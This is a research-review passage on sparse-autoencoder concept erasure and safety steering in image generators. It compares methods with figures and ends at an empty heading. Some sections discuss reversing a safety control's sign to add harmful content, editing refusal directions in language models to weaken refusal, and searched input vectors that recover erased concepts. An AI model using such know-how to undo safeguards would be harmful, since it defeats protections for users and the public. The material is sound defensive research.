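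The top-scoring features seem to detect what they should. Cywiński and Deja mapped them back onto the images and found that the butterfly features were active on the butterfly whatever the style, while the features for a brick-like style were active on the patterned background and not on the object. A simple classifier given only about two features per object could usually identify the object the model was drawing. Randomly chosen features also did clearly better than guessing, so features outside the top-scoring ones carry information about an object too.

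### Turning a feature down

To erase a concept, SAeUron changes its features and leaves all others as they are. If a selected feature is above its usual average in a patch, the new value is

zᵢ′ = γ μᵢ zᵢ

where μᵢ is the feature's average on images with the concept and γ is a negative number that sets the strength. Suppose zᵢ = 2, μᵢ = 0.8 and γ = −5. The new value is −8. Simple removal would have set the feature to 0, a change of 2 along its decoder direction. This edit makes a change of 10.

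Cywiński and Deja tested the method on UnlearnCanvas, a public benchmark of 20 objects and 50 painting styles. It includes a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to draw all of them, and classifiers that recognise them. Each test prompt asks for one object in one style. If the target is "dogs", the removal score is the share of dog prompts whose pictures the classifier does not label as dogs. One retention score measures how often the other objects are still recognised, and a second does the same for the styles.

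Styles were easier to remove than objects. Using one feature per denoising step and the same strength for every style gave a removal score of 96.8%, with both retention scores above 98%. Objects needed 1.9 features on average and a separate strength γ for each object, between −1 and −30. Their removal score was 84.2%, and the edits preserved other objects in 90.1% of cases and styles in 76.8%.

Objects are harder partly because an ordinary SAE can spread a concept over several features. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to prevent this. It starts from a trained SAE, assigns each concept to its highest-scoring feature and trains further. The main new term in the loss is −log σ(v), where v is the assigned feature's value before the top-k step and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This term is small only when the feature is strongly active in pictures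 of its concept. Another term penalizes object features that rise and fall together with style features.

The concept then concentrates in one feature. The highest score of any feature for "flowers" rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404. An engineer no longer has to find the right combination of features, so choosing the settings for a concept takes 7 trial runs, compared with 210 for an ordinary SAE. Cassano and colleagues also ran SAeUron's public code on the same test, where it averaged 82.3% across the three object scores, compared with 91.5% for SAEmnesia.

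Some similar concepts still share features. Cats and dogs have the same most active feature at 10 denoising steps in SAeUron, and also at 10 in the main version of SAEmnesia. SAEmnesia's training separates objects from styles but does not separate objects from each other.

Nudity is spread across many more features than a style is. On the 4,703 risky prompts from the previous section, a detector counted 743 exposed body parts in images from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. SAeUron cut the count to 18, but it had to steer 205 features. SAEmnesia cut it to 47 by steering one feature and to 9 by steering two.

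Cassano and colleagues chose two features because they had trained this SAE with two labelled prompts, one for a naked man and one for a naked woman. Their choice therefore doesn't show that the generator encodes nudity in two directions. The number of features depends heavily on how the SAE was trained, since the same generator needed 205 with one SAE and 2 with another. The improvement also can't all be attributed to the second feature, because the two-feature version used a strength about twelve times as large.

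### What steering did to the pictures

None of these scores measures the quality of the edited picture. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), some of whom also developed SAEmnesia, examined image quality for four SAE methods, including SAEmnesia, in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*. They compared steered with unsteered activations, checked the images for defects, and tried a different way of using the same features.

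Three of the methods, SAeUron, SAEmnesia and G-SAE (a supervised SAE originally developed for language models), ran on the UnlearnCanvas version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The fourth used an existing SAE for SDXL Turbo, a newer model that can generate an image in a single step. To check each image for defects, the researchers prompted Qwen2-VL, a model that can describe pictures, to reject any that had a large blob that broke with the surrounding style, were almost uniform in colour, or had a faint ghostly shape on a flat background. It rejected 2% of the unsteered images from Stable Diffusion and 1% of those from SDXL Turbo, but between 43% and 61% of the steered images.

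This may be because steering at a typical strength pushed many entries in the activations outside the range that the generator normally produces. Vectors that usually have a length of around 100 reached around 1,000. With SAeUron and SAEmnesia, about half the steered vectors had lengths outside the normal range, and with the other two methods nearly all did.

The remedy, which Cassano and colleagues call patch embedding replacement, uses the SAE only to find the concept. A patch counts as part of a horse if at least one horse feature is above its average there. The method marks these patches and their neighbors, then overwrites each marked patch with the activations of a randomly chosen unmarked patch from the same image and denoising step. It has no strength setting to tune, and every vector that goes back into the denoiser is one the denoiser has just produced, unless every patch in the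 image is marked, in which case the method uses random noise.

| SAE | Generator | Entries outside normal range when steered | Defects when steered | Defects with patch replacement | Object removed with patch replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 27.6% | 57.0% | 16.3% | 85.4% |
| SAEmnesia | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 28.0% | 49.8% | 15.5% | 91.4% |
| G-SAE | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18.8% | 43.1% | 22.5% | 94.0% |
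| Existing SAE | SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 61.0% | 8.0% | 14.4% |

This is good evidence that the intervention causes most of the defects, because both versions use the same SAE to find the object. Replacement also preserved more of what should have stayed. With SAEmnesia, for example, the classifier still recognised the style in 98.0% of images, up from 88.5%, though removal fell slightly, from 94.7% to 91.4%.

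The lowest defect rate in the table, 8%, is for SDXL Turbo, where the object disappeared from only about 14% of the images, with or without the remedy. An edit that leaves most of the objects in place has fewer chances to ruin a picture, so the 8% is less impressive than it looks. The 14% is a rough figure because the classifiers were trained for a different generator.

Removal also depends on which patches are replaced and what replaces them. When SAeUron's features marked the patches and the method left out the surrounding border, the removal score fell from 85% to 49%, presumably because the neighbouring patches held enough information to rebuild the object. Copying from the nearest unmarked patch also worked worse than copying from a random one, with a removal score of 60% compared with 78% in a test with SAEmnesia.

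People found defects in more of the steered images than Qwen2-VL did. Eighteen annotators reviewed 150 images and found defects in none of the unedited ones, 90.7% of those from SAEmnesia and 10.0% of those with patch replacement. Qwen2-VL's rates for the same images were 10.0%, 39.5% and 14.0%. The table's defect rates for steered images are therefore probably too low.

In a second study, 26 people compared SAEmnesia's images with the patch-replacement versions. Cassano and colleagues report that participants preferred patch replacement in 95.5% of cases, but this excludes ties. Of all 1,183 judgments, 74.8% favoured patch replacement, 3.6% favoured SAEmnesia, 19.5% rated both images bad and 2.1% rated both good. The margin is convincing, but the judgments covered only 47 pairs of images.

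The remedy hardly helped for some objects. With SAeUron's features, the defect rate fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds and from 74.5% to 5.9% for bears, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and it stayed at 31.4% for humans. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object. A method that overwrites patches is limited by how accurately it locates the object. It also cannot make a smile slightly weaker, because it either replaces a patch or leaves it alone.

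### Why a good detector can be a poor control

Controlling a concept requires much more of a feature than detecting it does. For detection, the feature's value only has to be higher where the concept is present than where it is absent, so that a threshold can separate the two. The feature does not need to contain everything the model knows about the concept, and its decoder direction is not used. For control, changing the feature must change the concept without changing other things, and must produce activations that the later layers can handle.

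If a vector has length 100 and its horse feature has the value 4, setting that value to zero is a small change, and the image will often still contain a horse. Other features carry information about the horse, the SAE leaves part of the activations unexplained, and the word "horse" still reaches the denoiser through other layers. The engineer therefore raises the strength. With γ = −20 and an average of 1.5, the feature's new value is −20 × 1.5 × 4 = −120. Although the feature was a good sign of a horse, the edit has now moved the vector by 124, more than its original length.

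The negative sign is also a problem because the encoder never produces a feature value below zero, so the decoder never had to learn what a negative amount of "horse" should mean. Large positive values would also leave the normal range, but they would at least have the same sign as values seen in training. Cassano and colleagues point to similar findings for language models, where SAE features detected concepts well but steered the models less effectively than simple alternatives.

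The removal score on UnlearnCanvas rewards edits that are too strong. It counts an image as a success if the classifier no longer recognises the horse, so a grey blob passes as easily as an empty meadow. The retention scores don't penalise the blob either, because they come mostly from prompts for other concepts, where the horse feature should rarely be active. Someone who chooses γ to maximise these scores can therefore get excellent results on the benchmark with a strength that ruins the target images.

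The example pictures in *SAEmnesia* do not show the quality of the images behind its object scores, because the two were made with different settings. For the pictures, the researchers set γ to −1 and edited only the last 25 denoising steps to reduce defects. For the object scores, they edited every step and mostly used strengths of −5 or stronger. The nudity test has the same weakness, since a low count of exposed body parts is easier to achieve when most images are damaged. When *Look But Don't Touch* checked the images from the one-feature version, which had 47 detections, Qwen2-VL found defects in 98% of them. Patch replacement reduced the defect rate to 39.7% and the detections to 27.

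Cassano and colleagues propose a combined score that averages removal, the two retention scores and the share of images without defects. SAEmnesia drops from 91.5% to 81.2% on this measure, while patch replacement with the same SAE gets 91.4%. The combined score is still lenient, since a method that leaves defects in half of its edited images loses only about ten points. Reporting the defect rate separately is more informative.

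### Separating close neighbours

A gentler edit would still harm other concepts if they share the feature. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, try to prevent this sharing while the SAE is being trained. Their method, SAEParate, averages the features over the patches that attend most to the concept's words and scales the result to length 1. Call this vector u. For two samples i and j of the same concept, an extra term in the loss is

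−log [exp(uᵢ·uⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ·uₖ/τ)]

The sum runs over all other samples in the training batch, and τ is a fixed number that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar vectors from dissimilar ones. The term is small when uᵢ and uⱼ point the same way and the samples of other concepts point in other directions. SAEParate also adds a layer to the encoder, because the usual single layer can't separate the concepts as well.

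In the hardest test in UnlearnCanvas, an unlearning method must remove one combination of style and object, such as dogs in cartoon style, while the model can still generate cartoon flowers and dogs in ink. The benchmark has 50 such combinations. Two of its scores, style consistency and object consistency, cover prompts that share either the style or the object with the target, but not both.

| Method | Combination removed | Style consistency | Object consistency | Unrelated combinations kept |
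|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% |
| SAEmnesia, adapted | 81.0% | 59.6% | 11.2% | 54.6% |
| SAEParate | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 98.8% |

This large improvement matters for safety because harmful content often combines ingredients that are acceptable separately. But the researchers specified the 50 combinations they would remove before training the SAE. The training treated each combination as a concept in its own right and put extra weight on telling it apart from its half-matches. When Kim and colleagues trained an SAE on only 25 of the styles, it removed those styles in 97.0% of cases and the 25 left out of training in 72.6%. The rates for SAeUron were 99.8% and 51.0%.

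Dog breeds resemble each other more than dogs resemble flowers. Kim and colleagues erased golden retrievers and checked whether 13 other breeds were still recognisable. SAeUron removed the retriever in 75% of images, and only 33.1% of the other dogs remained recognisable as their own breed. SAEParate removed it in every image and left 77.2% of the other dogs recognisable. TRUST, a recent fine-tuning method, also removed every retriever and left 68.8% recognisable.

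Kim and colleagues also split nudity into two concepts, naked women and naked men. Erasing naked women with SAEParate reduced female detections from 340 to 89, while SAeUron reduced them to 253. The number of male detections stayed at 14. Erasing naked men removed all 14 male detections but also about a fifth of the female ones. The two concepts are clearly separable to some degree, but 14 detections are too few to show how cleanly. For a safeguard, 89 remaining detections would be a poor result.

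Damage to neighbouring concepts can accumulate as more concepts are erased. When Kim and colleagues erased five objects in a row with SAeUron, its average retention score fell from 98% after the first to 5% after the fifth. SAEParate's score was still 88% after all five. *SAEmnesia* describes a similar test with nine objects, including two of these five, in which SAeUron's retention score was 48% and SAEmnesia's was 61%. SAeUron's two results differ so much that the choice of objects and erasure strengths must matter a great deal.

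SAEParate might also cause fewer defects, since most of its strengths for single objects lie between −0.1 and −1, though those for combinations go up to −11. Kim and colleagues did not count defects in the edited images, and their main measure of image quality covers the images that the edit should leave intact.

Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, deal with the strength problem more directly. Their goal is to erase one person, for example Barack Obama, without affecting a related one such as Joe Biden. Like the earlier Concept Steerers, the method attaches an SAE to the text encoder. For each token it measures how far the features z lie beyond the average μ of the prompts to be kept, along a direction d of length 1 that points towards the unwanted person:

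a = max((z − μ)·d, 0)

z′ = z − s a d, with s between 0 and 1

If the average lies at 1 along d and a token lies at 5, then a = 4. The full edit moves the token to 1, and half strength moves it to 3. No permitted setting moves it below 1, and a token that starts below 1 doesn't move. The edit is the projection from the previous section with a different stopping point, and it prevents the extreme values that SAeUron's rule allows.

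Shivam and colleagues report that their method balanced erasing the target with keeping related people better than six others on 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities. They designed the score used for this comparison. They acknowledge that the limit applies to one direction and doesn't guarantee that every related person is preserved, since two politicians may differ very little along that direction. The identity tests used only Stable Diffusion 1.4.

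Another option is to remove the SAE before anyone uses the model. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE to calculate what one block of the denoiser would output if the features of the unwanted concept were suppressed, then fine-tunes the block to produce that output without the SAE. The finished model needs no extra code, which saves time. Xiahou and colleagues found that SAeUron made generation 73% slower on SDXL Turbo, though Kim and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 2% on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

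Xiahou and colleagues report that, across four concepts on SDXL Turbo, their method succeeded at erasure 36 percentage points more often than the best competing method and preserved image quality. They also saw gains on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The corrected outputs still come from suppressing features, so they could carry the same unnatural activations into the weights. Counting defective images, as *Look But Don't Touch* does, would be a useful check.

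### Results on newer generators

Most of the precise results above come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, models from 2022. The UnlearnCanvas version is an especially favourable case because its makers fine-tuned it on the same 20 objects and 50 styles used in the test. Its concepts may be more distinct than those of a general-purpose model.

The few results on other generators are weaker. On SDXL Turbo, Cassano and colleagues found that SAEmnesia removed 63.6% of the target objects and kept only 45.2% of the others. The average, 54.4%, is barely above the 50% that an unedited model scores. In a first attempt on a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion transformer, Kim and colleagues found that SAEParate removed the target in 71.7% of cases, compared with 43.3% for SAeUron, but kept fewer of the other objects (60.3% against 70.8%). Both teams caution that they scored the results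 with classifiers trained on another model's images, which lowers the scores by an unknown amount.

Kim and colleagues also point out that words and patches keep influencing each other in a transformer, so the concept can flow back in from the words and undo an edit to the patches.

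## Can a control that removes harmful content also add it?

An engineer can try to avoid this problem by editing the words' vectors before they reach the denoiser. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) does this with a control that has both a strength and a sign. Kim and Ghadiyaram say it can steer a picture away from a concept, such as nudity, or towards it. They built the control to make image generators safer, and it works well for that, but someone who can reverse its sign might get the content it normally suppresses.

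### One control with two directions

Concept Steerers trains an SAE on the activations of the text encoder. The user names a concept in words, for example "minimalist". The text encoder turns the name into vectors x_C, the SAE's encoder computes their features, and its decoder turns those features back into vectors. The method then adds these to the encoded prompt x:

x_steered = x + W_dec(λ Enc(x_C))

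A negative strength λ weakens the concept and a positive one strengthens it. The denoiser receives x_steered instead of the usual encoded prompt. The same SAE works for many concepts, and steering adds 0.14 seconds to the 3 seconds Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes to generate an image.

Kim and Ghadiyaram tested the control on the same 4,703 risky prompts as several of the studies above. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), an early paper on steering for safety, had collected them from real users. Nudity appeared in 17.8% of the unprotected model's pictures and in 0.36% with the control on, or about 17 pictures instead of 837. The other test used four sets of adversarial prompts, which other researchers had designed to get past safeguards. There the average fell from 87.05% to 4.28%. (The four separate rates for the unprotected model actually average 88.05%, so the paper seems to contain a small slip.)

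| Method | Nudity, ordinary prompts | Nudity, adversarial prompts | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 87.05% | 31.3 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.36% | 4.28% | 30.8 |
| MACE | 1.51% | 1.68% | 28.7 |
| UCE | 0.87% | 17.09% | 30.2 |
| Negative prompt | 0.74% | 26.98% | 30.1 |

Kim and Ghadiyaram claim that their method, Concept Steerers, has the best average result on the adversarial prompts, but MACE did better in their own comparison. MACE weakened the match between picture and prompt more, so Concept Steerers may still be the better compromise.

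The 0.36% somewhat overstates how well the control works, because Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the SAE on the same 4,703 prompts and compared layers and strengths on them. They didn't train on the adversarial prompts, which are a fairer test, but they ran the control at a higher strength there. An operator who can't tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones would have to choose one strength for both.

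In a small study of image quality, 22 people compared 50 harmless pictures made with and without the control. They preferred the steered picture 44.7% of the time and the unsteered one 44.9%. Nobody rated the pictures from which the control had removed nudity, the kind in which Cassano and colleagues found damage from other SAE methods.

Kim and Ghadiyaram's examples add only harmless concepts. Adding "minimalist" to a prompt for a landscape made the scene sparser, and subtracting it made the scene busier. On SDXL Turbo, adding "full shot" turned a close-up of a dog into a view of the whole animal and kept its head much the same. Adding "winter" removed the leaves from a tree but also changed the bench beside it.

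### The argument from symmetry

Subtracting a concept requires a vector that represents it. In Concept Steerers, that vector is v = W_dec Enc(x_C), and because the decoder is linear, the steering term is λv, where λ is the strength. Flipping the sign of λ therefore moves the encoded prompt the same distance in the opposite direction. If subtracting v removes a harmful concept because v represents it, then adding v should strengthen that concept, and a vector that isolates the concept better should also add it more precisely.

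In 2022, *Safe Latent Diffusion* described a way to steer the denoiser away from inappropriate content at each step, and warned that reversing this guidance could produce a model that generates mainly such content.

The first half of the argument is close to a mathematical fact, since anyone who has v also has −v, but the second half is a prediction about how the rest of the model will behave. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats whether adding a direction induces a behaviour and whether removing it suppresses that behaviour as separate tests. For harmful concepts, safety papers on image generators report only the removal test, since testing addition would mean generating harmful images. *Safe Latent Diffusion* presents the reversal as a possibility, and the best support for it comes from harmless concepts such as "minimalist" and "winter".

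### Where the symmetry breaks down

A test of removal is easier to pass than a test of addition, because even a grey blur counts as a picture without a horse. Success at removing content is therefore weaker evidence than the argument assumes that reversing the control would add it.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering*. They steered Infinity, a generator that predicts a picture piece by piece instead of denoising it, with a linear method that shifts and rescales each entry of the activations. The share of unsafe pictures fell from 31.74% to zero, but the output was close to noise, so the CLIP score fell from 0.33 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. There is no reason to expect that running this method backwards would produce recognisable harmful pictures.

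Even harmless concepts do not always work equally well when added and subtracted. When Kim and Ghadiyaram added the concept of zooming in, the picture became closer and clearer. Subtracting it zoomed the picture out but also blurred it.

The best direction for removing a concept may also differ from the reverse of the best direction for adding it. In *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) learn a vector for a concept by having a frozen model reconstruct pictures that show it from prompts that don't mention it, so the vector has to supply the concept. A vector for "running", learned from pictures of dogs, also made cats and people run. To suppress sexual content, Li and colleagues found it more effective to learn an "anti-sexual" vector from safe pictures and add it than to learn a vector for sexual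 content and subtract it. A published anti-sexual vector is less useful to an attacker than the symmetry argument implies, because it represents what the model should draw instead of sexual content.

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a direction that separates examples of a concept very well can steer a language model's behaviour the opposite way from what its sign suggests. A developer who relies on a detection test to choose the sign, without checking the output, could therefore ship a safeguard that increases the harmful content it was meant to remove. An attacker could find the right sign by trying both, so this is only a small obstacle to misuse.

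More elaborate controls are harder to reverse. The method of Chrabąszcz and colleagues, called CAT, changes activations z by

z′ = z + α C(z)(T(z) − z)

where both C and T work on the average of z over all tokens. T is a small network that learns to map the activations of unsafe prompts onto those of closely matching safe prompts, and to leave safe activations where they are. C is an optional gate, which equals 1 when the activations resemble unsafe ones and 0 otherwise. With a harmless prompt, T(z) − z should be small and the gate should usually be shut, so a reversed sign would change little. With an unsafe prompt it would push the activations somewhere that T never learned to reach.

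CAT cut the share of unsafe pictures from 33.91% to 6.96% on Z-Image, a diffusion transformer, and from 31.74% to 4.78% on Infinity, with almost no loss in CLIP score. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that a single linear direction can't capture even one category, such as sexual content. Their figures support this better for Infinity than for Z-Image. On Z-Image, a plain average direction with a simple gate cut the share of unsafe pictures in the sexual category from 41.46% to 7.32%, while CAT cut it to 4.68%. These percentages fit a test of 41 prompts, which would mean the two methods differ by about one picture. A single direction can evidently remove most of the unsafe pictures in a category in some models, and the symmetry argument still largely applies to those models.

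Steering can also strengthen only concepts the model learned in training. According to *Safe Latent Diffusion*, the same limit applies to removal. The method can suppress inappropriate content only because the model learned to recognise it, so the paper advises against removing all such content from the training data. Following that advice protects the control but also preserves the capability that a reversed control would need. The paper's own tests suggest that it is better to combine filtering with steering, since steering worked best on a model whose developers had already filtered the data. Filtering also leaves less harmful content for a reversed control to bring out.

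Strong steering damages images, so raising the strength does not get around these limits. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in language models. Steering a model more strongly towards a certain kind of question produced more such questions but eventually worse sentences.

### Who can turn the control

Someone can reverse the control only if they have white-box access or the operator lets users set λ. Kim and Ghadiyaram present it as a tool for end users, who could type in any concept. An operator who offered this would be adding a second prompt box, and would need to screen its text as carefully as the main prompt. Sliders for a fixed list of concepts would be safer. Some controls are limited by design, such as the rule of Shivam and colleagues, which can only reduce a person's likeness.

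Nobody can enforce such limits on an open-weight model, so it matters how widely one control can be used. Kim and Ghadiyaram argue that a single SAE could work for every generator with the same text encoder, and many generators share a few encoders. However, they trained a separate SAE for each of the three generators they tested, so the claim is plausible but not demonstrated. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) aims for wider transfer. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in a single sensitive attribute to estimate a direction from unsafe to safe in one model, with the aim of steering another model. Successful transfer would let a developer protect a new generator with little extra work, but it would also make a leaked or published direction usable on more models.

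### Safeguards that an edit could weaken

Adding a concept directly is not the only concern, since an edit could also interfere with an existing safeguard:

- **Erased concepts.** An edit might revive a concept if the erasure left it dormant in the model, as Chrabąszcz and colleagues say recent work suggests.
- **Steering modules.** Another edit might offset a module that steers away from harmful content, because such a module leaves the capability in the model.
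- **Refusal behaviour.** An edit to a language model inside the system could make it less likely to decline a harmful request.

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes SafeDIG, a steering module for FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. SafeDIG uses a sparse autoencoder to move unsafe activations towards safe ones or away from harmful directions. It reduced unsafe images on both models while preserving image quality.

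In language models, a *refusal direction* is the average activations when a model declines a request minus the average when it answers. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) take this direction from text alone and apply it to models that also read images or video, to make them refuse more reliably.

At first this made the models refuse harmless pictures too, because almost any picture moved the activations towards refusal. D'Incà and colleagues corrected for this by recording the average activations for randomly coloured images, which have no meaning, and subtracting that average. Their method, MARS, then strengthens refusal only if the corrected activations h_c already lean that way along the refusal direction d:

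s = max(h_c·d, 0) d

The method adds a multiple of s and limits the step size by the distance to the nearer of two averages, one for refused requests and one for accepted requests.

The five models tested refused between 0.2% and 22.9% of a set of unsafe images without MARS, and between 43.3% and 78.5% with it. Refusals of safe images rose too, to between 0.6% and 10.3%. Without the correction for pictures, one model refused 99.2% of safe images. Four of the models kept their scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, but Qwen3.5 fell sharply on one of them, from 50.8% to 38.2%.

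*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* finds that one direction is enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and that several directions work about equally well. Even five directions did not reliably control refusals in other contexts. A safeguard that depends on a single direction is easy to strengthen, and it may be just as easy to weaken.

All of this evidence comes from models that write text. There seems to be no published experiment that edits a refusal direction inside an image generator. The question still matters in practice because newer generators contain language models. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a version of Qwen3-VL as its text encoder, and D'Incà and colleagues tested a Qwen3-VL model. But a text encoder outputs vectors, not a reply, so it has no obvious way to refuse. The separate model that rewrites the user's prompt does write text and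 could refuse.

*Modal Aphasia* (2025) comes closest. It trained models that generate both text and images to refuse to draw feet, a harmless stand-in for a prohibited concept. The models usually refused when a prompt contained the word "feet", and never refused safe concepts. When the prompt used a rare expression for feet that the models also knew, only one model ever refused. This shows that refusal in such models can be shallow, but because the experiment changed only the prompts and not the activations, it doesn't show whether refusal lies along a direction that someone could edit.

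### Publishing directions for unsafe content

A researcher who finds a direction for nudity or violence has to decide whether to release it. The checklist for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, offers little guidance. One item covers whether authors describe safeguards for "data or models that have a high risk for misuse", such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets, but a concept direction is arguably neither data nor a model. The item on broader impacts lists gated release and monitoring for misuse as possible precautions, but does not require them.

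Authors answer the question about safeguards very differently. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), a study of activation steering, marks it as not applicable because the paper releases no new pretrained model or scraped dataset. *SPOT* (2026), which presents a method for safer image generation, answers no because its authors found no high risk of misuse. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) is the most cautious of these papers. It leaves out sensitive categories, withholds the raw explicit images and licenses its code to encourage responsible use.

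Statements about wider impacts vary just as much. Kim and Ghadiyaram have released their code, and their statement covers only the safety benefits. Chrabąszcz and colleagues have released code and matched pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. They identify no specific ethical concern, but acknowledge that a user could steer towards harmful objectives. *CASteer* (2025), a method for erasing concepts, calls for safeguards and usage guidelines in any deployment. The main risk it identifies is that someone could suppress truthful or beneficial content in order to deceive, which doesn't require reversing the method. *Safe Latent Diffusion* raises a similar concern about censorship and calls for anyone who uses its method to disclose what the model suppresses, which an operator can do by naming the concepts without publishing any vectors.

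*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) makes the most explicit case for publishing. It reports that removing certain directions makes a language model comply with more harmful requests, and it acknowledges the risk of publishing this. But misuse would require white-box access, and anyone with that access already has more direct routes, such as fine-tuning. For image generators, the obvious equivalent is an adapter. Publication also lets other researchers check the results, build safeguards from them and find their weaknesses. Secrecy may achieve little anyway, because a method like Concept Steerers can derive a direction from a few words.

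The argument that attackers have more direct routes to harmful content is strongest when the attacker is skilled. A ready-made vector could still help someone who can load a file but couldn't produce one, and nobody can recall it after release. If directions transfer between models, one file might also affect generators built after its authors assessed the risk. How much this matters is uncertain, because neither side has measured whether people use published directions to cause harm.

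The two sides disagree more about releasing finished vectors than about publishing methods. A paper can include its equations, code and harmless examples, which are most of what other researchers need to check the idea. Researchers can limit access to vectors for the most harmful concepts to people who have a reason to test them. This would be somewhat less convenient for researchers and would not stop a determined expert. The case for withholding vectors is much stronger for sexual content involving children than for nudity in general, because the possible harm is far greater and few researchers need the vectors.

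## Does an erased concept stay erased?

When a developer erases "church" from an image generator and then asks for a church, the edited model usually draws something else. This does not prove that the model has lost the ability to draw churches. Even an unedited generator draws a tidy picture when the prompt is a string of random letters, so the edited model may just be handling "church" as a meaningless word. If it has lost only the link between the word and the picture, some other input could still produce a church.

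### Avoidance and destruction

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call a lost link avoidance and a lost ability destruction. Bayes' rule gives one way to write down the difference. If y is the image and x the prompt, as in concept algebra, the score splits into two terms:

∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(y) + ∇ log p(x | y)

The first term on the right pulls the noise towards pictures that are likely regardless of the prompt, and the second pulls it towards pictures that fit the prompt. Avoidance changes the second term for certain words, so the word "church" no longer leads to pictures of churches, although those pictures remain as likely as before. Destruction lowers p(y) for pictures of churches, so no prompt should lead to one.

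UCE edits only the matrices that pass words to the denoiser, so it should produce avoidance. Gradient ascent should produce destruction, because it trains the model to be bad at denoising pictures of the concept.

The two outcomes should also differ in what the model draws instead. If the prompt no longer steers the model (avoidance), the replacements should vary as much as pictures made with no prompt. If the prompt still steers it but churches have become unlikely, the model should draw the nearest thing it still can. Lu and colleagues found roughly this when they tracked the output at increasing strengths of erasure. Gradient ascent often settled on one consistent substitute, while Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) gave more varied pictures. The researchers caution that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too.

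### Searching for what is left

Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten objects and three painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and then looked for the concepts in three ways:

- **Searched inputs.** An optimiser looks for an input that makes the edited model draw the concept. The most effective version searches the vectors that stand for words, including vectors that match no real word.
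- **Visual context.** The edited model receives part of a picture and completes it. The picture either has a hole in it or is an unfinished image that the original model began.
- **Altered trajectories.** The prompt stays the same, but extra randomness during denoising lets the image reach places it would otherwise miss.

A classifier measured how often the erased concept appeared, and how often the model could still draw unrelated ones.

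| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched vector | Image begun by original model | Extra randomness | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
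| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes the U-Net more broadly. RECE repeats a closed-form edit, each time targeting vectors that still bring the concept back. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for inputs that restore the concept, erases those too, and repeats the process.

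All seven methods seem to work when tested only with ordinary prompts, but their results differ widely when tested with the searched vectors. For UCE, the share of pictures recognised as the erased concept rises from 4.4% to 71.2%. The unedited model's share was 78%, so most of the ability to draw these concepts was still there.

STEREO's rate rises only from 0% to 6.3%, but it does worse when the original model has done the first fifth of the denoising, probably because STEREO trains against inputs found by search and not against unfinished images. Gradient ascent's rate of 3.2% on the same test suggests that the unfinished image doesn't reveal the concept by itself and that the edited model contributes too. This is more a research test than a practical attack, because anyone who can run the original model doesn't need the edited one.

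Extra randomness looks somewhat more effective in the table than it was, because Lu and colleagues tried several amounts and kept the picture closest to the concept. Still, the added randomness sometimes recovered a concept that the searched inputs had missed, including in models edited with STEREO or gradient ascent.

The inpainting figures are hard to use because the classifier was given the whole picture, including the part outside the hole, and so recognised the concept in 62 to 69% of images after every erasure method. The examples are more informative. In one, a model that had been edited with a task vector and had resisted the searched vectors filled a hole in Van Gogh's *Starry Night* with a recognisable piece of the painting.

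Methods that better prevent an erased concept from returning also tend to do more damage to other concepts. After STEREO, the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 52.8% of images, compared with 75.0% after UCE. Making churches unlikely probably also makes towers and arched windows less likely, which affects images of other buildings that have them. It is also unclear how much a perfect edit should remove. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's, and leave the question open.

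### Robustness without the damage

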